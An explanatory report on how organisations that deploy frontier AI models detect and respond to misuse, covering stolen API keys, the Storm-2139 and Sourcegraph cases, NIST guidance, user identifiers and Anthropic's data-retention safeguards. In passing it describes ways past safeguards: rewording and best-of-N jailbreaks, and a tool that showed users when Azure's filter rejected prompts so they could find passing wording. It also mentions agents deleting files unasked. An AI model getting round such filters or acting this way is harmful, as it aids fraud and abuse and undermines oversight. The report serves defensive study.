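# How organisations that deploy frontier AI models can detect, stop and report misuse after release

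## Who deploys frontier models, and what counts as misuse

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Most people use these models for help with writing, programming or research, but some use them to break into computer networks, run frauds, spread propaganda, track dissidents or look for help with weapons. The organisations that deploy the models can try to detect and stop this misuse, and how well they can do so depends on their position between the user and the model.

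A model's developer is the organisation that trained it. A deployer is any organisation that makes a model available to users, whether or not it trained the model. Some deployers are cloud platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, which sell access to many developers' models. Others are application operators, which build a model into their own product or internal tool, such as a bank's help desk or a coding assistant. Many large firms are both developers and deployers, and most of the published evidence on misuse comes from them.

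### One request, from end to end

A hypothetical travel agency has a chat assistant on its website but has trained no model. It rents Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) uses the pairing of Mistral and Azure as one of its worked examples.

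When a customer types a question, the agency's software adds standing instructions (answer only questions about travel, be polite) and perhaps the earlier conversation and some booking data, then sends everything to Azure under the agency's account. Azure checks the account, runs the text through a copy of the model on Microsoft's machines and meters the use for billing. Azure then returns the model's answer to the agency, whose software may trim or block it before the customer sees anything. Mistral trained the model, but none of these steps run on Mistral's own servers.

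If the assistant is an agent that can look up and book flights, the result of every search goes back to the model as a new request, so one instruction from the customer may produce dozens of exchanges between the agency and Azure.

### Four routes of release

Some deployment chains involve fewer parties than this. A developer can release a model by four main routes, and the party that runs it may differ from route to route.

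| Route | Example | Who operates the model | Who deals with the end user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own app | ChatGPT | OpenAI, the developer | OpenAI |
| The developer's programming interface (API), to which other firms' software sends requests | Duolingo Max, a language course that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 | OpenAI | Duolingo, the application operator |
| A cloud platform | Mistral Large on Azure | Microsoft, the cloud platform | The application operator that rents access |
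| Downloadable weights | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | Whoever installs it | Whoever installs it |

A model's operator is whoever runs the copy that answers requests, whether or not they own the computers. OpenAI may rent servers from a cloud company, as Stein and colleagues point out, but it still hosts its own models. A cloud company that offers Mistral Large as a ready-made service operates the model, but if a customer rents a bare server from the same company and installs a model there, the customer is the operator.

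A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights, the numbers that training produces. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A large company may serve such a model to millions of people, or one person may run it on private hardware with no deployer monitoring its use. That person usually downloads the weights from a third-party website that distributes them but doesn't run the model. The website can still set terms of service and act on reports of misuse.

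The same model can be available through all of these routes at once. A user who loses an account on the developer's app may find the model on a cloud platform, in someone else's product or, if the weights are public, on a download site.

### Misuse, accident and misbehaviour

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. NIST's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), use the word in the same sense. A threat actor is the person, group or state body that tries to cause the harm.

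Whether harm counts as misuse depends on intent. If a pharmacy's AI assistant tells a customer to take the wrong dose, that is an accident, which NIST's draft excludes. If an agent deletes a company's files without being asked, the model has misbehaved. If a disgruntled employee tells the same agent to delete those files, that is misuse, even though the damage is the same.

Attacks on the AI system itself, such as stealing a model's weights, are a further category. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists cyberattacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Misuse more often comes from a customer with a working account who uses it for a forbidden purpose, sometimes by jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the model's safeguards fail.

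These distinctions are harder for a deployer to apply in practice. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical worldwide network of AI agents that work together to steal trade secrets about American computer chips, using cyberattacks, deceptive emails and data analysis. Nobody can tell who has been prompting them. An intelligence service might be responsible, or, for at least the first few days of an investigation, it might seem possible that the agents are doing something their owners never intended. A deployer would have to respond before it knew which explanation was correct.

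Asking a model for sexual images of children, or for intimate images of a real person who has not consented, is misuse regardless of who asks or why. NIST gives both as examples of harm that misuse already causes.

Misuse is harder to identify in security testing. Companies hire testers to break into their networks before criminals do. A tester might describe a server to a model, ask which known flaws would let an outsider in, and then ask for code that exploits one of them. A criminal could make the same requests. The tester has the owner's permission, but the prompt can't prove it because anyone can claim to have permission. NIST's draft lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the misuses to guard against, and it also advises developers to consider penetration testing, the same work described here, to find out how well they protect their models.

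A capability like this is called dual-use. If a deployer refuses every such request, defenders lose a tool, but granting them all also helps attackers. A deployer that flags the honest tester has produced a false positive, which means it has mistaken legitimate activity for misuse.

Whether someone misused a model is a separate question from how much risk the model added. NIST applies its guidelines to marginal risk, meaning the additional danger a model introduces compared with the tools people already have. A scammer who asks a model to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email is clearly misusing it, but the added risk is small because a spell-checker would have done nearly as well. Deployers with limited staff have reason to consider both misuse, to decide whether a rule was broken, and marginal risk, to decide how much effort the case deserves.

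### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

Before release, developers measure their models' performance on dangerous tasks and employ red teams, testers who act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. NIST recommends both practices. It also describes seven challenges in managing misuse risk, which together explain why a good test result still leaves much uncertain.

Much of the difficulty comes from the models being general-purpose. A model trained on a very broad range of data ends up in fields and products its developer never considered, and developers cannot write test questions for uses that nobody has thought of. They also cannot determine a new model's abilities from its size. More data, computing power and parameters tend to improve performance, but NIST treats them as rough guides whose relationship to any particular dangerous skill is uncertain.

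Testing for misuse also requires someone to play the threat actor. A developer may not have a criminal group's patience or a state's infrastructure. It may also have nobody who can judge whether an answer would really help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because that knowledge is closely guarded. Some tests should not be run at all, such as making a volatile chemical or intimate images of a real person to see whether a model helps.

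Testers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that resemble the real thing. NIST asks that a proxy be at least as easy as the harm it represents, so that if a skilled red team fails at the proxy, an attacker will probably struggle with the real task. Where the red team is weaker than the attackers it imitates, NIST suggests compensating by giving it extra access to the model or by splitting a complex task into pieces beforehand. This is sensible, but someone still has to estimate how much weaker the red team is, and when the attacker is a well-funded state, that estimate will be mostly guesswork.

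Even a perfect measurement of the model would describe only part of the danger. Serious harm usually takes a chain of steps, and a model helps with only some of them. A person planning a chemical attack needs materials, equipment and a way to release the product, and controls on the materials may matter more than anything a chatbot says. Tests of a model can therefore overstate the danger, and NIST warns that a low-cost early benchmark may also suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test does not confirm. Tests can also understate the danger, because a group that already has everything else may need only modest help from a model.

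A model that has learned to decline harmful requests will often comply if the user reframes the request or adds text to it. NIST finds that there are few techniques for checking whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions.

What people can do with a model also keeps changing after it is tested. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish risks that testers miss from risks that did not exist at the time of testing. New risks can come from connecting a model to outside tools, better agent software, automated ways of writing prompts, or small updates that nobody tests again. Their fictional scenario about stolen chip secrets begins when a company, after a long period without trouble, raises the number of requests users may send per hour. Agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run properly. Startups sell them to ordinary customers, and journalists later discover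 that opposition forces have used them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The underlying model stays the same throughout, so a careful test at launch could have been right about it and still have missed what happened. The scenario shows only that such a thing could happen, though it doesn't depend on unusual bad luck.

Testing before release is still useful, and it matters more for open-weight models because a developer can do little once copies are in circulation. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, treats evaluations before release as one of five current kinds of safeguard, alongside filtering training data, further training, monitoring and access control. The evaluations help developers set the conditions of release and adjust them later.

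The methods are also still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027, is about measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

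### Where the idea of monitoring after release came from

Writing in September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what to do once a dangerous model was in use. They borrowed a procedure from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for incidents, watch for them, act and then recover. They proposed five kinds of response, from restricting particular users to shutting the model down. They focused on catastrophes and wrote for developers that keep control of access to their models.

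A year later Stein and colleagues extended the idea to governments and to a wider range of harms, including discrimination in hiring. They wanted officials to connect information about who builds on a model, how people use the resulting applications and what incidents follow. As precedents, they cited the US Food and Drug Administration, which tracks the effects of medicines after approval, and transport safety boards, whose crash investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. Both papers rely on analogies with other industries, and neither measured how much misuse a deployer would catch by monitoring.

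NIST turned the idea into official advice in its guidelines. Their sixth objective, to monitor and respond to misuse, includes asking the other companies that distribute a model to monitor too and to share information about that monitoring. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024. More than 70 experts commented on it, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft on 15 January 2025. The second draft, which was open for comment until 15 March 2025, added material for companies other than developers, although developers remained the main audience.

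NIST does not appear to have made the guidelines final. Its list of current drafts still included the second draft on 2 March 2026, and its news list for the centre responsible showed no final version in early December 2026. The draft has still had some influence. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to use it, labelled as a draft, in a series of guides to securing AI systems. The guidelines have always been voluntary for deployers, and are best read as a careful account of the problem.

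The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called CAISSI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its term for AI, and that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. This is why "SI" appears in the titles of recent NIST documents.

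Its later work examines monitoring as a separate subject. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three practitioner workshops and a literature review to describe gaps, barriers and open questions. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on handling AI incidents. In its account of the workshop, published in November, NIST still listed the need to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the responsibility.

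## Who is best placed to see misuse

Deployers often see misuse before developers do, because they deal more directly with the person responsible. They hold records that never reach the developer, and when they run an open-weight model themselves, nobody else is monitoring its use. Developers, however, have a wider view and more specialists. In some documented cases, an outsider reported the problem before either had dealt with it.

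### What the deployer knows

A deployer knows what its product is for, which helps it recognise requests that are out of place. For example, a question about how to find the open ports on a company's server is routine in a security firm's tool but unexpected in a travel agency's booking assistant. A developer that receives the same words through its API may have little information to distinguish the two cases.

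An application operator also has the user's login history and payment details and, if the product is an agent, a record of the emails the agent sent or the purchases it made. Victims tend to complain to the company whose name or web address they can see. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, argued that the companies using an AI system know the most about its context and what people did with the results.

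The deployer may also have more freedom than the developer to read the traffic. A company that gives its staff an AI tool can often set the rules for reading their prompts, while the developer's terms of service may restrict the developer's access to the same text.

An application operator can also act against a single user. When Microsoft's reviewers confirm abuse on its Azure cloud, they email the customer, usually allow it to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend it, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a Virginia court case. But that customer may be a business, and suspending it would cut off all of its honest users, whereas the business can close one account. Microsoft's code of conduct therefore requires customers that build on its AI services to look for fraudulent behaviour by their own users, at sign-up and afterwards.

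Deployers are best placed to see misuse when the model is open-weight. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once developers publish the weights, they can no longer monitor use or trace an incident to its source. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it was describing a limit on its own oversight. A hospital that installs such a model on its own servers is the only party able to monitor it, so no logs exist unless the hospital keeps them. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

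### What the developer knows

A threat actor may spread its work across accounts with twenty products, so that each operator sees only a small part of it, which may look harmless. A developer that serves all twenty products through its API can notice the same prompts or methods recurring.

A company that runs a model can also employ investigators to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from hacking to biological misuse, that involved models Anthropic had both trained and served. Its investigators found several criminals who used different tools and appeared unconnected, and judged from their methods and aims that they were probably affiliates of one extortion group, ShinyHunters. They tied another actor to Russian espionage through its targets and techniques. Few organisations such as travel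 agencies employ anyone who could do this work.

Sometimes no application operator sits between the developer and the person misusing the model. Google's threat intelligence team found experimental malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that requests code from the Gemini API to carry out the next stage of an attack. The team also reported a rise in distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. An application operator may mistake such an attacker for a valuable customer, and the loss falls on the developer rather than the operator.

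Developers also have the most insight into a model's design and baseline abilities, according to NIST. This helps when someone has to decide whether an answer was dangerous. A developer that still controls its model can also change it to protect everyone who uses it from a new jailbreak, whereas an operator can protect only its own product. With open weights, a fix works only where the people running the model choose to install it.

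Most of these advantages depend on the developer running the service or receiving information from whoever does. A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud may see none of the traffic. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even developers that provide their own API see little of what people do with the answers.

### A stolen key

In a hypothetical case, a small company sells a coding tool that uses a frontier model rented through a cloud platform. The company's servers identify themselves with an access key, a string of characters that works like a password. On a normal day, the platform receives 2,000 requests made with this key from two networks, one for the company's servers and one for its office. Then an engineer accidentally leaves the key in public code. Thieves find it using programs that search for exposed keys, and soon the platform is receiving 60,000 requests a day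 from forty networks.

The company may not notice the theft, because the thieves send their requests straight to the cloud platform, bypassing the coding tool. The tool's logs still show 2,000 requests. The other 58,000 appear on the platform's usage page and, eventually, on the bill. Anyone at the company who compares the two figures will quickly see the problem, since they know the company has no servers on the other thirty-eight networks. If nobody compares them until the invoice arrives, the theft could run for weeks.

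The cloud platform can see the jump in traffic as it happens, along with the network addresses and usually the text of the requests. It doesn't know the reason for the jump, since a successful product launch can also multiply traffic thirtyfold. The evidence of theft is much stronger if the requests are no longer about code, or if the same networks are using other customers' keys, which the platform can check but the coding company cannot. The platform can then disable the key, which stops the thieves but also stops the coding tool until the company installs a new key.

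The developer may see nothing, because the platform runs the model on its own machines. If the company had rented the model directly from the developer, the developer would have seen everything the platform sees here. It might also have recognised the requests, for example if its investigators had seen the same prompts on another account the month before.

If the thief instead steals one customer's login to the coding tool, every request passes through the company's servers and reaches the platform from the usual network, mixed in with everyone else's. To the platform, this looks like a busy day, but the company can see that a customer who normally asks forty questions is suddenly asking thousands, from a country where that customer has never logged in before. Whoever runs the service that the thief enters through is therefore best placed to spot the misuse early, and that may be a different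 firm each time.

### What happened in documented cases

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network of people who broke into AI services and resold the access. Microsoft was the cloud platform hosting DALL-E, an image model that OpenAI had trained. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often with different tiers of service and payment, and users then made images with them, including many sexual images of celebrities.

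The keys belonged to paying Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A program called de3u gave users a simple page for typing prompts. It sent each prompt through a relay server to Azure with a stolen key attached, formatted to look like a legitimate request. It also told users when Azure's filter had rejected their wording, which helped them find wording that would pass. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images this way.

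Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited content, and then found that the keys had been stolen. It sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. Its account of the discovery in the complaint omits what alerted it and when the abuse began, so readers can't tell from that account how quickly Microsoft noticed. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and members began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

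The stolen-key example fits this pattern. The images never passed through the customers' own products, and according to Microsoft, the platform found the misuse. A filter for harmful images would have missed part of it, because three of the people Microsoft sued had broken in but apparently made nothing that violated its terms. Microsoft could also see only part of the activity, since some of the relays worked with other companies' AI services too, and one used what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

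At Sourcegraph, an application operator that offers a coding assistant called Cody, an intruder came in through the operator's own systems. Sourcegraph's *Security update* reports that on 14 July 2023 an engineer accidentally published an access token with administrator powers, and the company's automated checks missed it. At 06:48 UTC on 30 August, someone used the token to take over the administrator's console. That person, or an associate, made an app that let strangers use the language model behind Sourcegraph's service. The strangers opened free accounts and asked the intruder to raise their usage limits. The app and its instructions drew close to 2 million views.

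Sourcegraph's staff noticed a large rise in API use, decided that it was not natural growth, and removed the intruder at 13:26 the same day, a little over six and a half hours after the takeover. The token had by then been public for more than six weeks. The case concerns stolen access, and Sourcegraph's account does not establish what the strangers did with the model.

Thefts of this kind can last much longer. According to Anthropic, an attacker in one of the ShinyHunters cases used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain during that time.

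Fraud committed through an ordinary account may be less conspicuous. Lovable, another application operator, lets people build a website by describing it, and hosts the result. The email security company Proofpoint sees such sites when criminals email links to them. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* reports tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in email every month from February 2025. One campaign that February involved hundreds of thousands of messages and reached more than 5,000 organisations.

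When Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable's trust and safety team had already discovered one group of the phishing sites, but others in the report were new to it. Lovable could inspect the finished sites and act quickly, and it took down one group of hundreds of web addresses within the week. But an outside company had been seeing the links for months. Another security firm, Guardio, had drawn attention to the problem in April, and Lovable added real-time detection and daily scans of published sites in July.

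The impersonated company may also notice the misuse. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a copy of the security company's own website that criminals made with an AI tool from Vercel. A developer that saw only the request to build the page might have struggled to tell it from a designer's legitimate work.

Firms that only deploy models rarely publish accounts like these. Sourcegraph had a reason to, because it needed to reassure customers after a breach. Most of what is public about Lovable's case comes from a security company that was investigating Lovable's users. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Developers with threat teams publish far more, so the public record overstates how often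 the developer notices misuse, and it is too sparse to show who usually notices first.

### Who NIST thinks should watch, and the industry's objection

NIST's 2025 draft guidelines list eight groups, besides the developer, that can help manage misuse:

- Compute providers, such as cloud companies, protect model weights and other sensitive parts of the system.
- Model hosting platforms, where people find and download models, set terms of service and monitor for misuse.
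- Companies that adapt a model, build it into an application or deploy it manage the risks of their own product, starting from what the developer tells them.
- App stores and other distribution platforms set terms, add safeguards to models that people can use directly, and monitor and report misuse.
- Independent evaluators and auditors check models and the developer's practices, and can bring evidence of real harm into risk assessments.
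- Academics and other outside researchers work on safeguards and on ways to measure the risk.
- Government agencies study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law and pass on information.
- Users and the public report misuse to the police, incident databases or the companies involved.

The entry in this list for compute providers, such as Azure, is about protecting the model and doesn't mention monitoring how customers use it. But elsewhere NIST counts a cloud company's API as a distribution channel, so its advice that developers ask distributors to monitor use applies to Azure too. A cloud company that read only the entry for compute providers could miss this monitoring role.

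BSA objected to this advice when it appeared in the first draft, in 2024, arguing that how much a developer can see depends on how the model is released. Through an API, the developer can see some of the model's use but may not know the context. If a software company builds the model into an online service, the developer typically can't tell which of that company's customers sent a request, and the company may disguise the data. If a customer installs the model on its own premises, the developer can't see any of its use, and with open weights it doesn't know who the customer is either.

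BSA argued that asking distributors to watch for misuse would not solve this. Many software companies have promised their business customers not to look at their data, and several firms may stand between the developer and the final customer, who have no direct contact with each other. BSA wanted NIST to recognise that deployers might be better placed to see misuse. By "deployers" it meant the businesses that use the finished system, a narrower group than the deployers discussed here.

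This description of who sees what is largely right, but a company can monitor a good deal without reading its customers' data. Sourcegraph's first clue was a rise in requests, and the owner of a stolen key can detect the theft by comparing two totals.

A provider can also promise confidentiality and still monitor for misuse. By default, Azure's OpenAI service stores prompts and answers for up to thirty days, and Microsoft's staff may read them only after an automated system has flagged them. Customers with sensitive data can apply to have this monitoring switched off. Who should store prompts at all came into dispute in 2026. NIST's second draft kept the advice that BSA opposed. It suggests a similar process, with cheap automated scanning first and human checks second, partly to protect privacy.

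BSA's objection holds where a customer runs the model on its own machines. No company further up the supply chain can monitor that customer's users, so the customer has to do it, even though it may be the firm least equipped to do so.

### Whether deployers will look

Organisations that are well placed to see misuse may not look for it. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues said that monitoring is costly and that qualified people are hard to hire. One said that companies have no incentive to build monitoring tools unless customers want to pay for them. Another, discussing models retrained to produce child sexual abuse material, said that many organisations don't monitor for this.

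Some deployers give up their main advantage, knowledge of their customers, from the start. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found criminals using a popular AI website builder that let anyone publish a site without confirming an email address or phone number. Such an operator knows hardly more about its customers than the developer does. Before Lovable made changes in July 2025, Proofpoint's researchers built working phishing sites on it with one or two prompts and were not stopped. Employers can also fail to see how their own staff use AI when people use personal accounts for work.

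A deployer's motive to look for misuse probably depends on who bears the loss. Sourcegraph reacted within hours when strangers were using a service it had to provide. A fake parcel-delivery page costs its host very little, and the loss falls on the people who type in their card numbers. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that deployers will notice theft from themselves sooner than harm to others, unless a contract, a regulator or bad publicity gives them another reason to look.

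For several types of misuse, there is no good public case involving a firm that only deploys AI models. The table entries for those types are inferences from who holds which records.

| Type of misuse | Who is better placed to notice | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen access key | The cloud platform, or the developer if it runs the API | The requests bypass the application; its operator can confirm the theft from the bill |
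| Stolen login to an application | The application operator | It knows how that customer normally behaves |
| Phishing sites and other fraud | The application operator, if it hosts the result | It can inspect the finished site and receives complaints |
| Misuse of a workplace tool by staff | The employer | It knows each person's job and can often read the prompts |
| Sexual images of real people | Whoever runs the image model | The prompt or image is often enough to show the violation |
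| Hacking spread over many accounts | The developer, if it serves those accounts | It can connect activity that looks minor in each one |
| Requests for help with weapons | The developer for the danger of the answer, the deployer for the identity of the user | Judging the case takes both kinds of knowledge |
| Illicit distillation | The developer, if it serves the accounts involved | It can compare bulk collection across accounts and bears the loss |
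| Misuse of an open-weight model that an organisation hosts | That organisation | No one else receives the traffic |
| Misuse of an open-weight model on the threat actor's own hardware | Victims, security companies and police | No deployer stands between the threat actor and the model |

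## Keeping records: what to log, for how long and in whose hands

A deployer can find misuse only in records that someone has kept. Some detection needs very little data. The coding company whose key was stolen, for example, could have caught the theft by comparing two request totals. Recognising a hacker who works patiently takes far more data, including the text of conversations that customers consider confidential. In 2026 Anthropic and many of its business customers disagreed over who should hold that text, and in early December Anthropic was still rolling out its compromise.

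### What each record makes possible

| Record | What a deployer can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts | Recognise a forbidden request, or repeated rewordings of one that the model refused |
| Answers | Find out whether the model refused or helped, and how much |
| Tool actions, such as searches, emails, purchases and commands | See what an agent did, which the prompts may not reveal |
| Account | Connect one user's requests and close the right account |
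| Payment | Link accounts that share a card, and spot stolen cards |
| Network address | Notice a login from an unfamiliar place, and link accounts that use the same connection |
| Time | Put events in order and notice sudden bursts |

Suppose the travel agency from the first section lets its assistant book flights, and a fraudster with a batch of stolen card numbers asks it for cheap refundable tickets. Each prompt looks like an ordinary booking request, but the tool log shows forty bookings in an hour, the payment records show forty cards in different names, and the account is a day old. If the agency kept only the conversations, it would struggle to detect the fraud.

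An application operator generally has to collect these records itself. Anthropic's Compliance API feeds activity data into a customer's security software, but the data does not include prompts or answers for the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for companies that build on its models. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises operators to store an ID with every API call so that they can find a particular request later. Without one, an operator that receives a warning from the developer may have to search thousands of conversations for the one that caused it. The document also advises companies using Bedrock to save prompts and answers in their own Amazon storage.

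Records need to be fullest for agents, because agents take actions as well as produce text. If a company's agents can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells the company to keep audit logs and to compare each proposed action with what the client has authorised before the agent carries it out.

### Blocking one user instead of a whole company

When a request for help with a pathogen reaches a developer through another company's application, the developer usually can't tell which user wrote it, so it can only warn or cut off the whole company.

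OpenAI's remedy is an optional field called `safety_identifier`, which the operator attaches to each request. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks for a string unique to each user and tells operators to hash the username or email address first. A hash function turns text into a scrambled string. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can simply run the function backwards to recover the text. For visitors who have not logged in, the operator can send a session ID instead.

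The travel agency's software might turn a customer's email address into a string beginning 7c41 and send that string with every request the customer makes. If OpenAI's systems find a serious violation, OpenAI can block 7c41 and notify the agency, which finds the matching account in its own records. OpenAI never learns the customer's name, and the agency's other customers can keep using the assistant.

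Operators that leave the user identifier field empty are more likely to lose access to the model. According to OpenAI's current documentation on safety checks, a company whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole company loses access. When the operator supplies identifiers, OpenAI can start by delaying answers to the suspicious user while it runs extra checks, and it blocks that user only when it is highly confident of a violation. These individual blocks currently apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a single user after human review and warnings.

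OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a biologist whom it blocks by mistake depends on the operator to find a way round the block. The operator also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new email address produces a new hash. It must also send the same identifier separately through each of OpenAI's APIs, because the identifier does not carry over between them.

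Hashing also protects privacy less than it appears to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. An operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash, but then the same person has a different identifier at every operator, so the developer can no longer use identifiers to link that person's accounts across products.

Anthropic similarly lets operators choose whether to pass on user IDs, and advises them to hash any they send. Vercel, which runs a gateway between applications and several developers' models, has its own field for these IDs, so an identifier can still reach the developer when a request goes through another company.

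### How Bedrock kept prompts from developers until June 2026

Companies that didn't want a frontier model's developer to see their prompts could rent the model through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, copied each developer's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team controlled. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore had no access to Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the models' answers.

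AWS did not keep the text either. In April 2026, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page in AWS's main user guide, described a process in which classifiers scanned the traffic and no person read it. AWS might share anonymised statistics from the classifiers with model developers. A developer could learn from these that some of its model's traffic was harmful, but not what the users had asked or who they were.

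On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has the stronger safeguards. Anthropic required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. This overrode zero data retention, under which nobody stores prompts and answers after the model has responded.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may be even harder to recognise from a single exchange. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open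 them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

On Bedrock, customers had to change a setting before they could use the new models. In June, AWS's *Data retention* listed a mode with no storage, a default mode in which AWS might keep data but did not pass it to the developer, and `provider_data_share`, which let AWS pass data to the developer. Fable 5 was available only in the last mode. Customers using older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 did not have to share anything with Anthropic, even if their account had the sharing mode switched on.

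### What customers objected to

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that AWS told customers their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" after they opted in. Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis argued that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock, its position as a neutral party between companies and developers. One German Reddit user said the rule would be a deal breaker. Another commenter had health data that could not legally go to Anthropic without a separate contract, and didn't know whether Anthropic would sign one.

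Farris also criticised how AWS introduced the change. A single command could switch on data sharing for a whole account, and anyone with the right access key could send it before the security team had heard of the feature. AWS recorded the command under a different label from the rest of Bedrock's activity, so existing monitoring tools might miss it. A company could use a control to forbid the setting everywhere, but according to Farris, AWS had not published the instructions for doing so when the models launched.

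The two companies described the location of the data differently. AWS said the data left its boundary, while Anthropic's help page said that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris pointed out that both could be true if the conversations were kept in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. A hospital or a law firm may care more about who can read the text than about where it is stored.

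Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models to comply with a US export-control directive. The models later returned with the retention rule still in place. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, though it gives no count. It names the ARC Prize Foundation, which did not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The article also quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic accepted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not follow.

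### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise the company had worked out with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. The conversations must still be stored for a time, but the customer can hold them. With all the options switched on, the system works as follows.

1. Prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, such as an Amazon S3 account. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
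2. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it and logs each access.
3. Automated software reads a rolling window of the traffic, comparing activity over time and across accounts. It looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone is using stolen credentials.
4. When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case and sends it to the customer. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's staff look up the conversations in their own storage.
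5. Those staff decide whether the misuse is real and what to do about it. Nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations.

The customer holds the keys but must let the monitoring software use them so that it can scan the data. As the DeepLearning.AI article points out, promising that a company's employees can't see the data is different from promising that its systems can't. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud platform runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

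The software needs stored traffic because each step of an attack can look harmless on its own. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic described in September. In that operation, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case is good evidence that such attacks happen, but little evidence of how many a system with 30 days of stored traffic would catch that a check on each request would miss.

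Anthropic's announcement does not cover what happens if a customer ignores a flag. Checks on single requests continue, but they are poor at catching the kind of attack the flag is for, so someone with a stolen key could carry on until the customer reads its queue and disables the key. Anthropic's investigators would not examine the conversations, so they could not use them to recognise a known group's methods or to warn other victims. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank can probably do that at night and at weekends, but a small software company may not.

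The design is also weak where the customer, or the employee who reads the alerts, is the threat actor, because the warning then goes to whoever it is about. Anthropic's large customers wanted protection from outsiders and rogue agents, so it makes sense to send the flags to their own security teams. This is less suited to dealing with a company that opens an account to misuse the model.
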